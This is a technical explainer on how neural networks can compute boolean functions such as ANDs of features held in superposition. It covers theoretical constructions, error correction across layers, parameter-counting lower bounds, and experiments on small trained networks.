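To compute ANDs of n features, Hänni and colleagues change the bias to −(n − 1), so a neuron turns on only when at least n of its features are active. The read-off vector again averages over the neurons that read all n features. There are dpⁿ of these on average, so p has to grow with n. With d = 10,000, keeping an average of 25 such neurons requires p = 0.05 for pairs, 0.14 for triples and 0.22 for groups of four. When all but one of the features in a group are active, each active feature outside the group adds about p to the reading, so the error grows with p, but the layer makes 166 million three-way ANDs of 1,000 features readable.

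Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni also found that neurons with bias −1 can provide these larger ANDs unchanged. To read a three-way AND, we add the readings for its three pairs and subtract the average output of the neurons that read all three features. When all three are active, the result is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. When two are active, it is 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. This method needs enough neurons that read all three features of each triple. In the example with 1.25 such neurons per triple on average, about 29 percent of triples have none.

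Many-input ANDs are enough to compute any shallow circuit in one layer. In a circuit of depth L, where each gate has at most two inputs, each output depends on at most 2ᴸ of the original features. Any boolean function of those features is a weighted sum of their ANDs, possibly with a constant. For example,

(x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃ = (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) − 2(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃).

Hänni and colleagues place groups of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 to 2ᴸ, and form the weighted sum with a single read-off vector. For superposed inputs they give a width of Õ(√m), but the uncertainty over √m and m^(2/3) also applies here.

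The weights in the sum also multiply the errors. In the example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 4, so the reading can be off by up to 4ε. For the XOR of four features, the total is 40, and for eight features it is 3,280. The number of neuron groups also doubles with each extra level of the circuit. One layer is therefore practical only for very shallow circuits, and deeper ones require stacking layers and controlling the error between them.

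### Random layers

The sparse layer needs its weights to be 0 or 1 in the right proportion and its biases to be −1. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with weights drawn from a normal distribution and all biases equal to 0 also solves universal AND. For fixed s, a width of order 1/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The idea is easiest to see with neurons that square their total instead of applying a ReLU. Let w_k and w_l be a neuron's weights from features k and l. If both features are active, the squared total contains the term 2w_k·w_l. We multiply each neuron's output by its w_k·w_l and average over many neurons. Every other term averages to zero because the random weights are as often negative as positive. If the weights have variance 1, the average is 2 when both features are active and 0 otherwise, so half the average is the AND.

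For ReLU neurons, Hänni and colleagues use a simpler read-off vector. Its entries all have the same size, and the entry for a neuron is positive if w_k and w_l have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. There are again three cases.

- **Neither feature is active.** The neuron's output doesn't depend on w_k or w_l, so the positive and negative entries cancel on average.
- **Only feature k is active.** The output depends on w_k, but the sign of w_l is still random, so the entries cancel again.
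- **Both are active.** Weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. If no other feature is active and the weights have variance 1, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33. The difference is the signal, and the size of the entries is set so that the reading comes out at 1.

The signal gets weaker as more features are active, because the other features add variation that blurs the difference between the two groups. If the read-off vector gives 1 for a present AND when five features are active, it gives about 1.9 when two are active and 0.68 when ten are. The detailed version of the theorem therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, which for boolean features means nearly the same number of active ones. Hänni and colleagues can drop this assumption by adding a small network that evens out the lengths,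 but the construction then has three layers instead of one. With squaring neurons, the average signal is the same however many features are active.

With 10,000 neurons and five active features, the readings of a random layer have a standard deviation of about 0.13. On a typical input, about 27 of the 499,490 absent pairs will have readings of 0.5 or more by chance. The sparse layer of the same size has about fifteen false readings at that threshold and almost none at 0.9. Raising the threshold helps less in the random layer, because its errors go in both directions and some true ANDs would fall below 0.9.

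Random layers do have an advantage when the inputs are in superposition. The sparse construction needs each neuron to respond only to the features on its list, and overlapping feature vectors prevent this. In a random layer, every neuron responds to every active feature, and only the signs distinguish one pair from another. This is why m can be any fixed power of d in the corollary, with an error of about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors.

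This doesn't contradict the estimate that a layer can compute with only about d² features. That limit comes from the number of parameters needed to pick out particular new features for later use. In Universal AND, the read-off vectors pick out the features, and their parameters aren't counted.

The theorem has limited implications for learning, but it makes it easier to believe that networks compute with superposed features, because the weights don't have to be delicately arranged. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had already suspected this in their post. If they are right, a network only has to learn a read-off vector for each AND it needs, not the ANDs themselves.

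However, building the read-off vector in the proof requires knowing every weight and which pair to look for. During training, gradient descent must find 10,000 suitable entries without this information. Hänni and colleagues note that they are concerned with whether a linear readout exists, not with a learnable formula for it. The theorem also doesn't show that a layer will stay close to its random starting point during training. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network trained on universal AND learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron is useful for every output, instead of the sparse construction.

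If random weights make every pairwise AND readable, a linear probe can find "is a question AND mentions a dog" in an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the direction it finds explains 80 percent of the variance. They suggest the same effect might explain why probes can read arbitrary XORs of features from language models. To show that a model uses an AND, a researcher would have to change the activations along the AND's direction and check whether the model's later computation changes as expected.

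## How deep and how large can boolean circuits in superposition be?

In a circuit with several layers, some gates take the outputs of other gates as inputs. When a network computes such a circuit in superposition, those inputs already contain errors, and every layer adds more interference. Hänni and colleagues found ways to stop the errors from building up, as did Adler and Shavit, who also proved a limit on how many gates a network of a given size can compute.

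### How errors grow

If every reading entering a random AND layer is within ε of its true value, the error bound that Hänni and colleagues prove for the resulting ANDs includes a term √s·ε times powers of log m. With nine active features, √s is 3, so even without the logarithms, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 after four layers. Errors of opposite sign may partly cancel in practice, but we can't rely on that for a guarantee.

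Widening the layers only delays the point at which errors become too large. Interference falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the layer width, so quadrupling the width halves the starting error. If errors triple at each layer, halving the starting error allows less than one extra layer.

Boolean features offer a way out, because a reading of 0.1 almost certainly stands for 0. Two ReLU neurons can correct it by computing

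3·ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(z − 2/3),

which is 0 for any reading z below 1/3 and 1 for any reading above 2/3. But correcting every feature separately would take 2m neurons, and the purpose of superposition is to have fewer neurons than features.

### Rounding neurons instead of features

The error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues avoids this by rounding the totals at the neurons. Each feature gets a random set of about K = √(d/s) neurons and a random plus or minus sign for each one.

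1. It reads every feature with the feature's old read-off vector.
2. It adds each reading, with the right sign, to every neuron in that feature's set.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

A later layer reads a feature by undoing the signs and averaging over the feature's set. The first two steps are linear, so a single d-by-d matrix performs both, and the m readings don't need their own neurons. The rounding function is a staircase with four steps, each of which takes two ReLUs, so each neuron in the description above requires eight ReLUs.

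With perfect readings, each neuron's total would be a whole number, because every active feature in it contributes +1 or −1. Errors in the readings add noise. A neuron takes input from about mK/d features whose errors have random signs, so the noise is about ε√(mK/d). The rounding removes this noise completely if it stays below 1/3.

Some error remains because active features can share neurons. With K = √(d/s), a feature shares about one neuron on average with the other active features, and each shared neuron shifts its reading by 1/K. The new error is therefore about √(s/d), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the old error's size within the permitted range. A network can keep the error at a fixed level by alternating AND layers with correction layers. Such a network should also be insensitive to small changes in its activations, which is one reason researchers have looked for plateaus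 around the activations of language models.

### The deep-circuit theorem

Hänni and colleagues use this layer to prove a result about deep circuits. If a circuit has m gates in each layer and its depth is at most a fixed power of m, its outputs can be read to within ε from a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) and twice the circuit's depth. The depth doubles because each layer of gates needs an AND layer and a correction layer. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is s-sparse, where "negligible" means smaller than any fixed power of 1/m.

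The factor s² matters at realistic sizes. For a million features with ten active, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and s² is 100, so even without its logarithmic factors the formula gives a million neurons, as many as the circuit has gates in a layer. The formula gives fewer neurons than gates per layer only if s is below m^(1/6).

The exponent 2/3 comes from the correction step. The AND step doesn't require it, because a random layer can make ANDs readable when the number of features is any fixed power of d. For fixed s, increasing the number of neurons per feature, K, makes each shared neuron matter less, so the error after correction is about 1/K. At the next correction, that error produces noise of about (1/K)·√(mK/d) = √(m/(dK)) at each neuron. The noise stays small only if m is at most about dK.

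This favours a large K, but only up to √d. Beyond that point, features share so many neurons that the error stops falling, while each neuron takes input from more and more features. Setting K = √d allows about d^(3/2) features, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3).

At moderate widths, the correction layer may not help at all. Suppose that d = 10,000, there are only as many features as dimensions, s = 4 features are active, and an AND layer leaves errors with a standard deviation of s/√d = 0.04. If each feature has 50 neurons, each neuron takes input from about 50 features, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28, and about a quarter of the neurons round to the wrong number. With the number of features still equal to the width, that share falls to 2 percent only at a width of about 160,000.

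### A limit from counting

A better construction might need fewer neurons, but Adler and Shavit show that there is a limit. They consider an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs. Different lists need different parameter settings, since a network with the same parameters would give the same outputs for both. There must therefore be at least as many possible settings as possible lists.

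Suppose we want a million ANDs of a million features. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so specifying the pair for one output takes log₂(5 × 10¹¹), or about 39 bits. A million outputs take about 39 million bits. With 8 bits per parameter, the network needs about 4.9 million parameters. If they form one square weight matrix, the layer has at least about 2,200 neurons. A network that spreads the work over several matrices can be narrower, because the bound applies only to the total number of parameters.

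In general, the parameters must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the number of bits per parameter and the number of square matrices are constant, the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Equivalently, a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. With 10,000 neurons and 8-bit parameters, one square matrix can specify at most about 17 million ANDs of the same number of features. Using 4-bit parameters would roughly halve that number, so the bound also limits how far a network can be compressed.

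The 39-bit figure applies if the order of the outputs matters. In a network with superposed outputs, the order determines which feature vector carries each result. If later layers can adapt to any order, the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs. This takes about 20 bits per AND and lowers the minimum to about 1,600 neurons.

A limit remains even if the network is allowed to make errors. To show this, Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which makes exactly one of the wanted ANDs true. They pick a collection of tasks, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε still matches its own task more often than any other, so its parameters must still identify the task. If the tasks differ only in how they order a fixed list of a million ANDs, a network without errors needs 18.5 million bits, and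 one that fails on 10 percent of the test inputs needs at least 14.5 million.

The choice of test inputs affects how many parameters a network needs. If the test used every input with two active features, only one in 500,000 would make a wanted AND true. A network with no parameters could then output 0 for everything and almost always be right. A language model that only needs to do well on common text could also use fewer parameters.

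The bound also doesn't apply to any particular list of ANDs. A list with a simple pattern may have a short description, as universal AND does. A trained language model computes a single function, so the argument doesn't show how many parameters that function needs.

Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound to language models by training one architecture on many shufflings of the same text. If every shuffling produced a clearly different model, a text of r words would require on the order of r log r bits. They do not prove that the models would differ, and it seems doubtful. Two random shufflings have the same word frequencies and hardly any other pattern to learn, so models that don't memorise the text would probably be very similar.

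### Why storing is so much cheaper

A 10,000-dimensional space can hold ten billion feature vectors with overlaps below 0.1, but a layer of that width can compute only about 17 million chosen ANDs under the assumptions above. Adler and Shavit call this gap between storing and computing features exponential, because storing m′ features can take as few as O(log m′) neurons.

Computing with features takes much more information than storing them. To store an input with five active features out of a million, the activations only have to identify those five, which takes about 93 bits. To compute a million chosen ANDs, the weights have to specify which two features go into each, which takes 39 million bits. The information needed for storage grows with the logarithm of m, the number of features, while the information needed for computation grows slightly faster than m′, the number of ANDs.

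### Computing through channels

Adler and Shavit give a network that computes m′ chosen ANDs using O(√m′·log m′) neurons and O(m′ log² m′) parameters, with its inputs, outputs and neurons all in superposition. The number of neurons is within a factor of order √log m′ of their own lower bound. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 3.7 for a million ANDs.

The simplest version gives each wanted AND a channel, a random set of about log m′ neurons. These channels resemble the random groups that Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni used for chosen ANDs. Both input features of the AND connect to every neuron in the channel with weight 1, and a bias of −1 keeps each neuron at 0 unless at least two active features connect to it.

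The network then averages over each channel and writes the results into a new superposed code, in which each output feature has its own random set of neurons. The construction uses large matrices with a row or column for every feature, but we can multiply these in advance. The finished network contains only d-by-d matrices, so it doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature.

This method works well if each feature appears in only a few ANDs. The feature influence of an input is the number of outputs it can affect, which for a list of ANDs is the number of ANDs that contain it. "Mentions a dog" might have low influence, while "is a question" might have high influence because it combines with thousands of other features.

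Features with an influence of at most m′^(1/4) are light, and the others are heavy. For a million ANDs, the boundary is about 32. If we set the constants to 1 and use natural logarithms, each channel has about 14 neurons and the layer has about 13,800. A light feature reaches at most about 440 neurons. Two active light features that aren't in the same AND have about 14 of these in common by chance, which is no more than the size of one channel. A feature that appeared in 1,000 ANDs would reach most of the layer, and the channels could no longer separate the ANDs.

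Adler and Shavit therefore divide the ANDs into three cases.

- **Two light features.** Each AND has its own channel, as described above.
- **Two heavy features.** Each feature has one random set of neurons, which it uses for all its ANDs. The network reads an AND from the neurons that belong to both sets, as in the sparse layer for universal AND. With a million ANDs, each heavy feature again has about 440 neurons, and each pair shares about 14. This works because a million ANDs can contain at most about 63,000 heavy features.
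- **One heavy and one light feature.** The heavy feature has a random set of neurons, and the light feature connects to a random selection of the neurons in that set.

The method for the mixed case fails if a heavy feature appears in more than √m′ ANDs (1,000 in this example), because too many light features would then share one set of neurons. Adler and Shavit give these "super heavy" features separate input dimensions and connect each one to a constant fraction of the neurons. If two are active at once, they activate so many neurons that the mixed ANDs become unreadable. An extra neuron detects this and forces all the mixed outputs to 0, while the part of the network for two heavy features computes their AND.

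With a million random ANDs of a million features, the average influence is 2, so nearly every AND falls into the first case. In universal AND with 1,000 features, every feature has an influence of 999 and is heavy. Adler and Shavit expect influence to usually be low in real networks. They give no measurements from language models, but they report that later work found similar channels in small trained networks.

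The constants make the construction larger than you would expect from the formula. With a million ANDs of a million features and two active inputs, it needs about 55,000 neurons to bring the average noise at a neuron below 1/4, even before allowing for chance variation. That is 25 times the lower bound, but about 1/18 of the million neurons needed to give each AND its own.

### Unlimited depth, few active features

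Each set of ANDs takes a constant number of layers. Between sets, the network rounds every value up to 1/4 down to 0 and every value from 3/4 upwards to 1. Because the correct values are 0 or 1, this removes the error completely. We can check a finished layer on every possible pair of active inputs and draw new random weights if it fails. Adler and Shavit can therefore chain as many layers as they like, with no error on any allowed input.

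The main proof allows only two active features at a time. Most of the method also works for any constant number, but the neuron that detects two super heavy features does not. It would suppress a correct mixed AND if two super heavy features and one light feature were active together.

To handle more active features, Adler and Shavit split the features at random into two halves, give each half its own copy of the network, and repeat this many times. With enough splits, any two active features will share a copy with no other active feature. The number of copies grows as s·2ˢ·log m.

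With five active features, a given pair is alone in one of the two halves with probability 1/16. Covering every set of five among a million features takes about 1,000 splits, or about 2,000 copies. If each copy had 1,000 neurons, the copies would use two million neurons in total, twice as many as computing each AND with its own neuron. At this size, the general construction therefore saves neurons only when very few features are active. Lists without super heavy features don't need the copies.

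### Small errors and rare errors

Both constructions round their neurons, but one needs about m^(2/3) neurons and the other about √m·log m, because they require different things of the readings. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, distinguish reproducing each feature's value with a linear readout from recovering which features are active by comparing each reading with a threshold. The first is never exactly possible for all features when m > d, but the second can succeed without any errors.

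For the linear readout, they use the limited rank of the table of readings to bound the error. If each feature's reading of itself is scaled to 1, some other feature must change it by at least

√((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This is about 1/√d when the number of features m is much larger than the dimension d, so it is about 0.01 for a million features in 10,000 dimensions. No error-correction layer can make all linear readings more accurate than that, whichever feature vectors it uses.

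Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within a small ε of the correct value, and ε cannot be much below 1/√d. To get that close, they must spread each feature over about √d neurons, so each neuron takes input from about m/√d features. The combined noise from these features limits m to about d^(3/2).

Adler and Shavit use only about log m neurons per feature. If an absent feature shares one of its neurons with an active feature, its reading is off by about 1/log m, far more than 1/√d. But very few absent features share a neuron with an active one, and the rest have readings of exactly 0. The average squared error is still about s/d, close to the minimum for a linear readout. Each neuron takes input from far fewer features, though, so the total noise is low enough for m to approach d², apart from logarithmic factors.

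The exponent 2/3 therefore comes from requiring every reading to be accurate. A circuit in superposition doesn't need that accuracy, as long as the neurons can still be rounded correctly. The improvement depends on having few active features, and constant factors could cancel it at realistic sizes. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m·log m is 13,800, although the first formula omits logarithmic factors and a factor of s².

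### Exact thresholds for pairwise AND

Most of these bounds don't specify the constants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate them for a simpler problem. They store m boolean features along random directions in d dimensions and choose s active features at random. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which adds the two features' readings and outputs 1 if the sum is above a fixed value. The width d includes only the dimensions of the stored vector, not the threshold units, and a million features would need about 500 billion of those units. The results therefore concern how many dimensions the inputs need, and they don't conflict with the counting bound.

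Without interference, the sum of a unit's two readings is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the pair's features are active. The natural threshold is 3/2. Interference gives each reading an error with a standard deviation of about √(s/d), and the unit fails if the combined error moves the sum across the threshold.

Li and colleagues compare two definitions of success. The stricter one requires the expected number of wrong outputs to go to 0 as the numbers of features and active features grow. The weaker one requires the probability that every output is correct to go to 1. The definitions differ because pairs share features. If one active feature has a reading that is far too high, many of its pairs with absent features can fail together. This may happen too rarely to violate the weaker definition but still add a lot to the expected number of errors.

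The formulas use λ₁ = √(2 ln s) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)). These are roughly the largest errors, in standard deviations, to expect among the active and the absent features respectively.

| Requirement | Threshold of the units | Dimensions needed | When m is vastly larger than s | For s = 10 and m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to 0 | 3/2 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16·s·ln m | 2,580 |
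| All outputs correct with high probability | 3/2 | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8·s·ln m | 2,190 |
| Expected number of errors goes to 0 | Best choice | 2s(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4·s·ln m | 1,520 |
| All outputs correct with high probability | Best choice | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2·s·ln m | 1,370 |

The second row comes from the pairs with one active feature. These are the most error-prone, because their sum should be 1, only 1/2 from the threshold. The worst such pair combines the largest error of an active feature with the largest error of an absent one, for a total error of about (λ₁ + λ₀)·√(s/d). This must be less than 1/2, so d > 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)².

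Raising the threshold helps because far more pairs have one active feature than two. With ten active features among a million, about ten million pairs have one active feature and 45 have two. Extreme errors are therefore more likely among pairs with one active feature, so those pairs need the larger margin. For the last row of the table, the best threshold is about 1.63. As m grows relative to s, the best threshold moves towards 2, which doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature and cuts the required width by a factor of four.

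The highest and lowest requirements differ by a factor of eight in the limit, but by a factor of only 1.9 for ten active features among a million. The limiting formulas ignore λ₁, which is too large to ignore here, at 2.1 compared with 5.3 for λ₀. The formulas would give 2,210 dimensions for the first row and 276 for the last, and 276 is too low by a factor of five.

The formulas for finite s are approximations that become exact only as the numbers grow, although Li and colleagues report that their more detailed analysis near the threshold agrees with simulations. All four figures are of the same order as the 1,500 dimensions that Vompa's formula gives for reading the features alone with a 1 percent chance of failure. So if each AND can have its own unit, computing the ANDs from superposed inputs requires few extra dimensions.

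A chosen list of ANDs may behave differently from the full set of pairs. If no two ANDs on the list share a feature, their errors no longer come in groups, and Li and colleagues find that both definitions of success then require the same width. They leave open whether the last row could be improved by letting each unit use its own weights and threshold instead of a common rule.

### What changes with graded inputs

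The counting argument doesn't depend on boolean inputs, because it counts the tasks that a network can be set to perform. For example, suppose that a layer only has to reorder m real-valued features, so that each feature's value ends up on its assigned output vector. There are m! possible orders, so a million features need at least 18.5 million bits of parameters, or about 1,500 neurons with one square matrix of 8-bit parameters. The bound for ANDs also holds if inputs can be graded as well as boolean.

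The lower limit on linear readout error doesn't need boolean features either. It follows from having more features than dimensions.

The constructions are much more fragile. In the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, a neuron that receives a single feature rounds a value of 0.3 to 0 and a value of 0.7 to 1. The layer therefore erases the information that a graded feature carries. Adler and Shavit's clean-up step likewise rounds values below 1/4 to 0 and values above 3/4 to 1.

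Graded values also reduce the margins in Li and colleagues' calculations. Two active features with the value 0.75 add up to 1.5, which is the natural threshold, so even the slightest interference can determine the output. The formulas in the table do not apply to such inputs.

A threshold can also detect features that aren't strictly boolean. Borobia and colleagues study features that are either 0 or at least some minimum value α. If α is above 0, a linear readout with a threshold may separate present from absent features, and raising α never reduces the number of features that can be active at once. If active features can come arbitrarily close to 0, no readout can separate all the present cases from the absent ones by a fixed margin.

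A threshold can then recover whether a feature is present, but not how strong it is. Any later layer that uses the strength also takes in the error accumulated so far, because there is no known correct value to round to. The results for deep circuits therefore depend on boolean values, although the limit on their size does not.

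## What do networks trained on boolean tasks learn?

Theorists chose the weights in all of these constructions. Two studies from 2025 trained small networks with one hidden layer to see what gradient descent finds instead. Adam Newgas trained networks on universal AND and found dense weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on single boolean formulas and found channels like the ones in Adler and Shavit's construction. The results probably differ because the networks had to produce different outputs.

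### Training on every pairwise AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a layer of d = 1,000 ReLU neurons on m = 100 boolean features, with exactly s = 3 active on each input. A linear readout, trained at the same time, had to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of features, or about five ANDs per neuron.

Neurons were the only scarce resource. Each feature had its own input dimension and each AND its own output, so neither the inputs nor the outputs were in superposition. The readout had ten million weights, so the limit on how many ANDs a given number of parameters can specify did not constrain the network.

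With three features active, three ANDs are true, 291 pairs have one active feature and 4,656 have none. Newgas weighted the squared error so that these three groups contributed equally, so an error on a true AND counts 1,552 times as much as an error on a pair with no active feature. Without the weighting, a network could get a low loss by outputting 0 for everything. Newgas also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

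### The two-valued circuit

After training, each neuron's 100 input weights had only two values, one positive and one negative, assigned to features in no visible pattern. Typically, the weight was 0.1 for a share p = 0.75 of the features and −0.25 for the rest. The weights average nearly 0, so other active features raise a neuron's total input about as much as they lower it. In the sparse construction, by contrast, most weights are 0.

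For any two features, the neurons fall into four classes.

| Class | Weight from feature 1 | Weight from feature 2 | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² = 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) = 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) = 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² = 6% |

Newgas gives the share of class C as p(1 − p), but the four shares would then add up to 1.125. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the neurons in each class output the following:

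| Class | Neither feature active | Only feature 1 active | Only feature 2 active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Without the ReLU, A + C would equal B1 + B2 on every input, so the whole signal comes from the ReLU setting some neurons to 0. The letters stand for class averages, so a neuron in the small class C needs a readout weight nine times as large as one in class A. The trained readout weights closely follow this pattern.

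Other combinations of the four classes give other functions of the two features. With the same example values, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) is their XOR. One worry about linear probes is that a probe trained on data where feature 2 is always absent could learn the XOR instead of feature 1, since the two are equal on that data. Newgas points out that the XOR needs larger readout weights, more than twice as large in the example, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights should favour feature 1.

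### How the error grows

When other features are active too, the errors for absent ANDs still cancel on average. If only feature 1 of the pair is active, neurons in A and B1 receive the same input from the pair and, on average, the same interference from other features. The same is true of B2 and C, so the positive and negative readout weights cancel. The errors in the sparse construction are all positive, so they don't cancel.

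Only random variation remains. The interference at a neuron has a variance proportional to s. It also spreads the neurons' totals over a wider range, so the pair's own weights less often determine whether the ReLU sets a neuron to 0. This shrinks the signal roughly as 1/√s, so the readout weights must grow as √s to compensate. The larger readout weights multiply the variance by another factor of s, while averaging over the neurons divides it by d. The squared error is therefore of order s²/d.

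Dense weights are much more accurate than sparse weights in this experiment. If we draw dense weights at random with the typical values above, the readings have a standard deviation of about 0.06 for pairs with one active feature and about 0.11 for pairs with none. A sparse layer of the same size with p = 0.1 has about ten neurons per pair. For pairs with one active feature, its readings are too high by 0.2 on average and vary by about 0.13. Under Newgas's weighting, its squared error is about five times that of the dense layer.

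Newgas argues that the dense circuit has lower error than the sparse one when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. This comparison uses the p that Hänni and colleagues prescribe, which is 0.67 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, so the "sparse" layer would also be dense. It also leaves out the sparse layer's systematic error of about (s − 1)p. If we include that error and choose the best p for each width, the sparse layer's squared error falls as d^(−2/3) for fixed s, while the dense layer's falls as 1/d. This supports Newgas's conclusion for small s, and over a wider range of s than the original argument does.

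But lower error can't be the whole explanation. Even with 4,950 neurons or more, the network didn't give each AND its own neuron, although that would eliminate the error. Newgas suggests that weight decay favours spreading each computation over many small weights.

### When training adds little

With about ten or more active features, some networks learned other solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than features. One was additive, with a reading of about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which gives 0.4 when one feature is active and 0.8 when both are. If pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally, a coefficient of 0.4 minimises the squared error. The estimate for the dense circuit explains why training might favour this solution. With ten active features and 100 neurons, s²/d is 1, so the noise is about as large as the signal.

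In other networks the first-layer weights hardly changed from their random starting values, and the networks learned the task through the readout. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights showed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas doesn't expect such clean two-valued weights outside toy models.

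A random layer already makes every AND readable, so training only has to find the read-off vectors. With the first layer frozen, fitting these vectors by least squares is linear regression, which has no bad local minima. This weakens the claim that the network learned to compute ANDs. The network also received the correct value of every AND during training, whereas a language model gets no labels for its intermediate features.

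### Reading a formula from the weights

Adler and colleagues gave their networks much less information. In their first example, the target was an OR of eight clauses, each the AND of two variables:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR … OR (x₁ AND x₁₄)

Each of the 16 variables appeared in one clause. The network had 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron, and the only label was whether the whole formula was true.

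The raw weights look random. To find the codes, Adler and colleagues used only the signs of the weights:

1. They separated the hidden neurons with positive output weights, which are evidence that the formula is true, from those with negative output weights, which are evidence that it is false.
2. They placed the variables of each clause next to each other.
3. For each clause, they listed the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive input weights from all the clause's variables. This list is the clause's code.

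The code for (x₃ AND x₁₁) contained neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for (x₉ AND x₁₃) contained neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. In each neuron with a positive output weight, the two variables of a clause had almost identical input weights. These neurons also had negative biases, as an AND requires. In networks trained on a plain OR of all the variables, the biases were close to 0.

Because codes overlap, two variables from different clauses can activate some of the same neurons. When x₃ and x₄ are active without their partners, neurons 0 and 4 wrongly push the output toward true. Neuron 3 cancels this through its negative output weight. Its input weights are positive for x₃ and x₄ but negative for x₁₁, so it responds much less when the clause containing x₃ and x₁₁ is true.

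Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute values of these weights and matched each variable with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This nearly always gave the correct pairs when the network had enough training data to perform well on new inputs. The first layer had therefore learned which variables belong together, information that a random layer would not contain.

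Further evidence comes from a network trained to detect whether a 128-bit input contained four consecutive 1s, again with only yes-or-no labels. Each position had a code of about 13 neurons, and codes shared about two neurons on average. Adler and colleagues used these codes to build a simple decoder, which located the runs exactly on 83 percent of inputs. On the yes-or-no question, the decoder had an error rate of about 7 percent and the network below 2 percent, so the codes leave out part of the computation.

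When Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of ORs, the hidden layer learned to detect OR clauses whose variables were all false. The output neuron then checked that there were no such clauses, which is logically equivalent to the target. They had expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs themselves. Each variable was true 75 percent of the time, so false was the rarer value. This suggests that the boolean theory's sparsity condition may depend on which value of a feature we call 1.

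### How many clauses a small network can learn

To see where the codes fail, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses. Each clause was the AND of four out of 32 variables. The false inputs had three of a clause's four variables active. Errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

With 64 neurons and four clauses, the average code contained 14 neurons. The codes shrank as the number of clauses rose, and errors began when the average fell below about two neurons. Codes remained more common than in random matrices, although the difference was small at 64 clauses.

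Adler and colleagues explain the shrinking codes by counting positive weights. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of those neurons' input weights are positive. With d neurons and m variables, this gives about dm/4 positive input weights. Each clause uses four of these weights in every neuron of its code, so with m′ clauses, the average code can have about dm/(16m′) neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 variables and 32 clauses, this gives 2 neurons per code, close to what they measured.

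This count isn't a strict limit, because each variable appears in several clauses and one positive weight can therefore belong to several codes. With 32 neurons and 128 clauses, the formula allows only half a neuron per clause, but random signs would already provide about one.

Lack of parameters doesn't explain the errors either. Listing 32 clauses of four variables takes about 370 bits, and the first layer has 1,024 weights, each able to hold several bits. Networks trained on two-variable clauses could also handle many more clauses. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks didn't really reach superposition, because errors began once clauses outnumbered neurons. Their results show that training can find channels, but not that it can find the large savings in the theory.

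The codes alone are also not sufficient. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, they formed within about two passes through the data, while the training error was still high. The error disappeared only after the neurons with negative output weights also changed. Many of these neurons developed a positive weight from one variable of a clause and negative weights from the other three. With weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, such a neuron outputs 0 when all four variables are active and 1 when one of the last three is missing, so it detects most near misses.

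### Reducing the overlap

The match between shrinking codes and rising errors is only a correlation. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested the connection by changing how much the clauses interfered, using formulas in which each variable appears in only one clause (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2025; ICML 2026).

A network with eight neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy on a boolean task with eight four-variable clauses. Kong and colleagues replaced each neuron with two, divided its input weights between them and continued training. They also removed the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4 percent when they kept each clause's variables together and to 88.7 percent when they split the weights at random.

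The clause-based split gives the network part of the answer, because it requires knowing which variables share a clause. The random split is a fairer test of whether interference matters, but it separates some variables that share a clause, which may explain its lower accuracy. An even random split keeps a given clause's four variables together in about 10 percent of neurons, so with eight neurons, about 43 percent of clauses have no neuron that reads all four.

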